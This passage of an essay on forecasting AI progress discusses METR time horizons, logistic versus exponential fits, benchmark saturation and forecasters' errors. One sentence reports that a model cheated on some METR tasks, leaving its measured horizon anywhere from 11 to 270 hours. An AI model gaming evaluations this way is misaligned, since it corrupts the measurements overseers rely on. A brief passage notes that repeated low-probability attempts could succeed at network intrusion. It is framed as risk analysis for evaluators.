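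An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the idea cannot work, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.67, this alone shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of eight, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7. METR checks its tasks for such faults, but a company's daily work has no such filter.

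METR measures how long tasks take skilled people who are new to them, and it thinks these times probably overstate how long an expert who knows the project would need. If those experts were three times as fast, a 40-hour METR task would count as about 13 hours of a company's work.

Naam's main point still holds despite these replies. A working week is still about 18 times the 2.2-hour horizon at 50% success in the table. METR itself found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two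 with the highest scores on its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Still, agents can be very useful without being reliable on their own. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, though running time doesn't measure the quality of the work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

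### Many users and single successes

Total use can grow smoothly even if each team starts delegating abruptly, because teams have different break-even points. Suppose these are spread evenly between success rates of 25% and 92.5%. If success rises by one point a month, about 1.5% of teams start delegating each month. The same averaging turns sudden gains on single questions into a smooth benchmark curve.

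Averaging works less well when many users change at once. If a new model raises success from 40% to 60%, then 30% of the teams in this example pass their break-even point on the same day. A single decision can also affect everyone, as when a regulator approves a use or an insurer agrees to cover it. Durner reports in *AI Jaggedness vs Transition Turbulence* that Helen Toner, interim executive director of CSET, has argued that AI progress brings thresholds and phase changes instead of tidy curves, partly because policy affects what people can do with AI.

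Averages can also be misleading about a dangerous ability that needs to work only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability q, its chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts is 1% when q is one in a million, 63% when q is one in 10,000, and 99.995% when q is one in 1,000. An agent with that last rate fails 99.9% of the time and would be useless to a business, but someone using it to try to break into a computer network would almost certainly succeed. The same applies to a mathematical proof, where one correct attempt is enough if somebody can recognise it. If failures cluster, however, this calculation overstates the risk, because an agent that can never do a task gains nothing from more attempts.

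To find out whether use changes suddenly, a company would have to track a fixed list of job types in each team every week. For each type, it would record how many jobs people delegate, how many the agent completes alone, how long checking takes and how much harm failures cause, including jobs whose outcome is uncertain. A sudden change would mean that teams went from delegating rarely to delegating routinely within a few weeks, while the agent's success rate rose by only a few percentage points. Giving teams a new model on different dates would help separate its effect from those of price, habit and company policy. For dangerous abilities, testers would need to report how many attempts they made and whether any succeeded, since an average success rate near zero could hide a single success that matters.

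## Whether a flattening curve means that progress is ending

Whether a flattening curve means that AI progress is ending depends on what the curve measures. A score on one test has to flatten because it cannot rise above 100%. The gains from one training method can also flatten, sometimes far below the test's maximum score. AI ability in general could level off over the years if developers ran out of new methods, data or money. Only this last kind of flattening would mean that progress is ending, and a flat score on one test is no evidence of it.

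### When a test runs out

According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), models scored 94% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. The score can rise by at most six more points, so it will stay nearly flat however much better models get at mathematics. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

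Yearly gains in a score shrink well before the score reaches its maximum. If a model's log-odds of answering correctly rise by 1 every year, its score gains 23 points in the year after it passes 50%, then 15, 7 and 3 points in the following years.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no maximum, but it stops being informative once METR runs out of longer tasks. In March 2026 its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR (2026). Metavert reports that only five took people 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on how runs are scored. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours by counting those runs as failures, 71 hours by leaving them out, and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.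 It had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, so the lowest figure would have looked like four months without progress and the highest like a more than twentyfold increase.

### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

Suppose three processes start at 1 and at first double every period. One has no limit, while the other two follow logistic curves with limits of 1,000 and 100.

| Periods | No limit | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 100 |
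|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

After four periods, the unlimited process and the one with a limit of 1,000 differ by less than 2%. After eight periods, the gap is obvious, but by then the process with a limit of 100 has almost finished growing.

Suppose a forecaster fits a logistic curve to three measurements of the process with a limit of 1,000, taken at the start, after two periods and after four. Perfect measurements give the right limit. If the last measurement is 5% too low, the fitted limit is 145. If it is 5% too high, no limit fits, because growth appears faster than exponential. METR gives this sensitivity as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons.

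Time horizons are much less precise than that, with ranges that often extend a factor of two in both directions. After t periods, the unlimited process is larger than one with limit K by a factor of

1 + (2^t − 1)/K

This factor reaches 2 only when the limited process is halfway to its limit, so a single measurement that could be off by a factor of 2 can't distinguish the two before then. A series of measurements can reveal the bend somewhat earlier.

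### The ceiling of one training method

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted logistic curves to this stage of training:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute spent on it, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). A is the ceiling for that method and data, C_mid is the midpoint, and B is the slope. The researchers measured pass rates on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

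The study's longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A logistic curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but did not change the logistic estimate. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points.

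This is a good forecast, but it was fitted to data that already showed the curve bending. The fitted midpoint was about 10,900 GPU-hours and B was 1.70. By the formula, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so the forecast covered only the last stretch of the curve. The same is true of the forecast for a larger model, which covered the rise from about 90% of the gain to 98%.

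The ceiling also depends on the method and isn't a fixed limit of the model or the test. The pass rate levelled off near 65%, on a test where 100% was possible. In an earlier version of the method, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. In another comparison, letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but moved the curve's midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. A developer who compared the two limits after a short run would have picked the one with the lower ceiling. The larger model had a higher ceiling, at 71%.

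The fits worked only for stable methods, because a rising logistic curve cannot predict a decline. Khatri and colleagues found that a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as too many answers ran past the length limit. Some runs with small batches also stopped improving on outside tests while their pass rates on the held-out problems kept rising.

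### The case for a plateau in general ability

General ability can keep rising after gains from one method flatten, if another method takes over. Scott Alexander gives the example of airspeed records in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Turbojets replaced propellers when propellers reached their limit, and the record rose through several such generations. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody was willing to pay for something faster.

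*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that AI may be near such a stop. METR had compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, and concluded that time horizons grow exponentially. It had also dismissed a logistic curve, but published no figures for that comparison. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that had set records between February 2019 and November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth in hours per year starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

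The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the logistic curve. They chose the curve to minimise squared errors in the horizon itself, so the newest models count far more than the old ones. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for a model with a one-minute horizon adds 1. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal proportional errors.

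Their second argument is stronger, because it explains how growth could look exponential for years and still be about to end. They treat a model's horizon as a product:

horizon ∝ base ability × (1 + γ × reasoning ability)

Here γ is a constant, and each ability follows its own S-curve over time. Suppose base ability rises tenfold and levels off, then reasoning multiplies the result by ten and also levels off. The total rises a hundredfold and can look like one steady exponential, although neither part kept growing. Extending that exponential means predicting that a third source of growth will arrive on time. In the fitted model, growth in base ability began to slow in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and growth in reasoning ability would begin to slow in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, then levelled off.

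Ge and colleagues did not claim to have shown that progress was ending. They thought continued exponential growth was also plausible, but wanted to show how weakly the data supported it.

### What later models did to the fit

Data available before the paper came out already conflicted with the first curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reports horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. That puts the inflection at about 1 hour 40 minutes and the ceiling at roughly 3 hours 20 minutes. Seven weeks before the paper, METR had added a measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the researchers' data. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, and even the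 bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, is well above the implied ceiling.

The second model has not done well either. In November 2026 Faisal reported that the exponential trend was unbroken. Ge and colleagues' forecast assumed there would be no new breakthrough, so they could answer that one had arrived. But unless someone defines in advance what counts as a breakthrough, they could explain any failed forecast this way.

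Alexander ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The other entries are United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasts that growth in solar power would do the same. Forecasters made these predictions repeatedly, but both trends continued. However, Alexander selected these examples and does not count how often predictions of a slowdown come true.

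Alexander agrees that every exponential ends, and says that the best way to predict when is to understand the process. For someone who knows nothing about it, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of

T / (T + t)

of lasting at least t more. Counting AI's current period of growth from 2019 gives T = 7 and a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The start date matters a great deal, however. Counting from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, gives about 55%. The rule is more useful for showing that an imminent end needs an argument than for estimating its probability.

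### Evidence of acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether progress had sped up, using four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and a measure based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to results from earlier models and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, as Ge and colleagues did, because the curves are judged only on results they were not fitted to.

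Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, but not on WeirdML V2. Two straight lines fit the data for those three best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the study does not establish an exact rate.

This counts against a single logistic curve for time horizons. The proportional growth rate of such a curve is

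r × (1 − h/K)

where h is the horizon, K the ceiling and r the initial growth rate. The rate falls from the very beginning, so the curve can only slow down on a logarithmic plot. A product of two S-curves can speed up for a while when the second starts to rise, so Epoch AI's result is compatible with Ge and colleagues' account of the past, though not with their first curve.

Epoch AI's study did not fully test the plateau hypothesis. None of its eight formulas levels off at a ceiling, although those made of two straight lines allow for a slowdown. The three measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works especially well, so progress may have been slower in other areas.

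### How forecasts fared

In 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The error is 62 points, or in log-odds

ln(0.94/0.06) − ln(0.32/0.68) = 2.75 − (−0.75) = 3.5

The same error in log-odds can be a small or a large error in points, depending on where the forecast lies.

| Forecast | Score if log-odds are 3.5 higher | Error in points |
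|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 24 |
| 15% | 85% | 70 |
| 32% | 94% | 62 |
| 90% | 99.7% | 10 |

Near a score p, a small change in log-odds changes the score by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at 50% but about 0.05 at 95%. The same error in log-odds therefore produces the largest error in percentage points when the forecast and the result lie on either side of the steep part of the curve. Todd's error of 3.5 in log-odds was still serious, because the odds of solving a problem were 33 times what the forecast implied.

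Todd gives two reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd set the forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster pace did not last. Second, Todd had not fully appreciated that on a curve like this, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a gain as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, those three gains are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2.

Most forecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By contrast, Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where a new OpenAI model raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra registered the forecasts.

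In January 2026 Cotra forecast in Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher number because growth might have sped up. After METR published its result for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

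The revision may have gone too far. In November the best models could finish tasks from a new set that were about a working week long, or roughly 40 hours. That is above Cotra's January median and at the top of the range, but well short of 100 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks had changed and the year was not over.

Cotra's January forecast for FrontierMath was about 80%. Epoch AI's index implied 85%, but Cotra lowered this, reasoning that progress slows near the top of a test. The index already allows for that slowdown because it uses a logistic curve to convert ability into scores, so the adjustment mostly counted it twice. The actual score was 1.4 higher in log-odds than the forecast. This error was much smaller than Todd's, but Cotra was forecasting less than a year ahead and already knew that models had reached 40%.

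### Forecasting with S-curves

A forecaster should extrapolate in log-odds, or on an ability scale, and convert the forecast and its range to scores only at the end. A forecast of 32% with a range of 1.5 either way in log-odds runs from 10% to 68%, so a single figure is not very informative on the steep part of the curve. If a benchmark has faulty questions, the forecaster should check them and lower the maximum score separately, rather than trim the forecast just because progress usually slows at high scores.

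Until the data extend well past the midpoint, forecasters should treat the ceiling as an assumption and show results for several values. They can do a simple check by refitting the curve without the last one or two measurements. If the ceiling moves a lot, as in the example with the 5% error, the data have not determined it. Forecasters should also look for results published since the dataset was compiled, a check that would have exposed the problem with Ge and colleagues' first curve.

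When developers adopt a new method, it is better to fit separate trends to the data from before and after the change, and to state how much weight each gets. Todd's forecasts, halfway between the two trends, were a reasonable hedge, but a range covering both would have expressed the uncertainty better. Evaluators should also introduce harder tests before models approach the maximum score on the old ones, and give both tests to the same models so that scores on the two can be compared.

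### Evidence of a real plateau

A plateau in general ability should appear on several hard tests with plenty of room left for higher scores, and in models from several developers. It should also last longer than measurement error can explain. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months and tenfold in a year. If two measurements can each be off by a factor of two, their ratio can easily be off by a factor of about 2.7. Three months without a measured increase would therefore mean little, but growth of less than about fourfold over a year would be good evidence of a slowdown. A full plateau would mean almost no growth over a longer period.

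Evaluators would have to rule out other explanations for a flattening curve. Developers may be holding back their strongest models, or the tested models may have had poor tools or too little time to reason. A bend in the horizon curve may also come from using human time as the unit, because Fithian found that difficulty rises unevenly with task length. The hard tests should include ordinary work as well as tasks that a program can mark, since Naam found much slower growth inside OpenAI than benchmarks suggested.

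Researchers would also have to find out why ability had stopped rising. If developers had stopped increasing compute, ability could be flat over time but still rise with compute, and more spending might restart progress. Flat results despite growing budgets would be more serious, especially if changes to the training method, such as the more precise arithmetic that raised the ceiling for Khatri and colleagues, no longer raised it.
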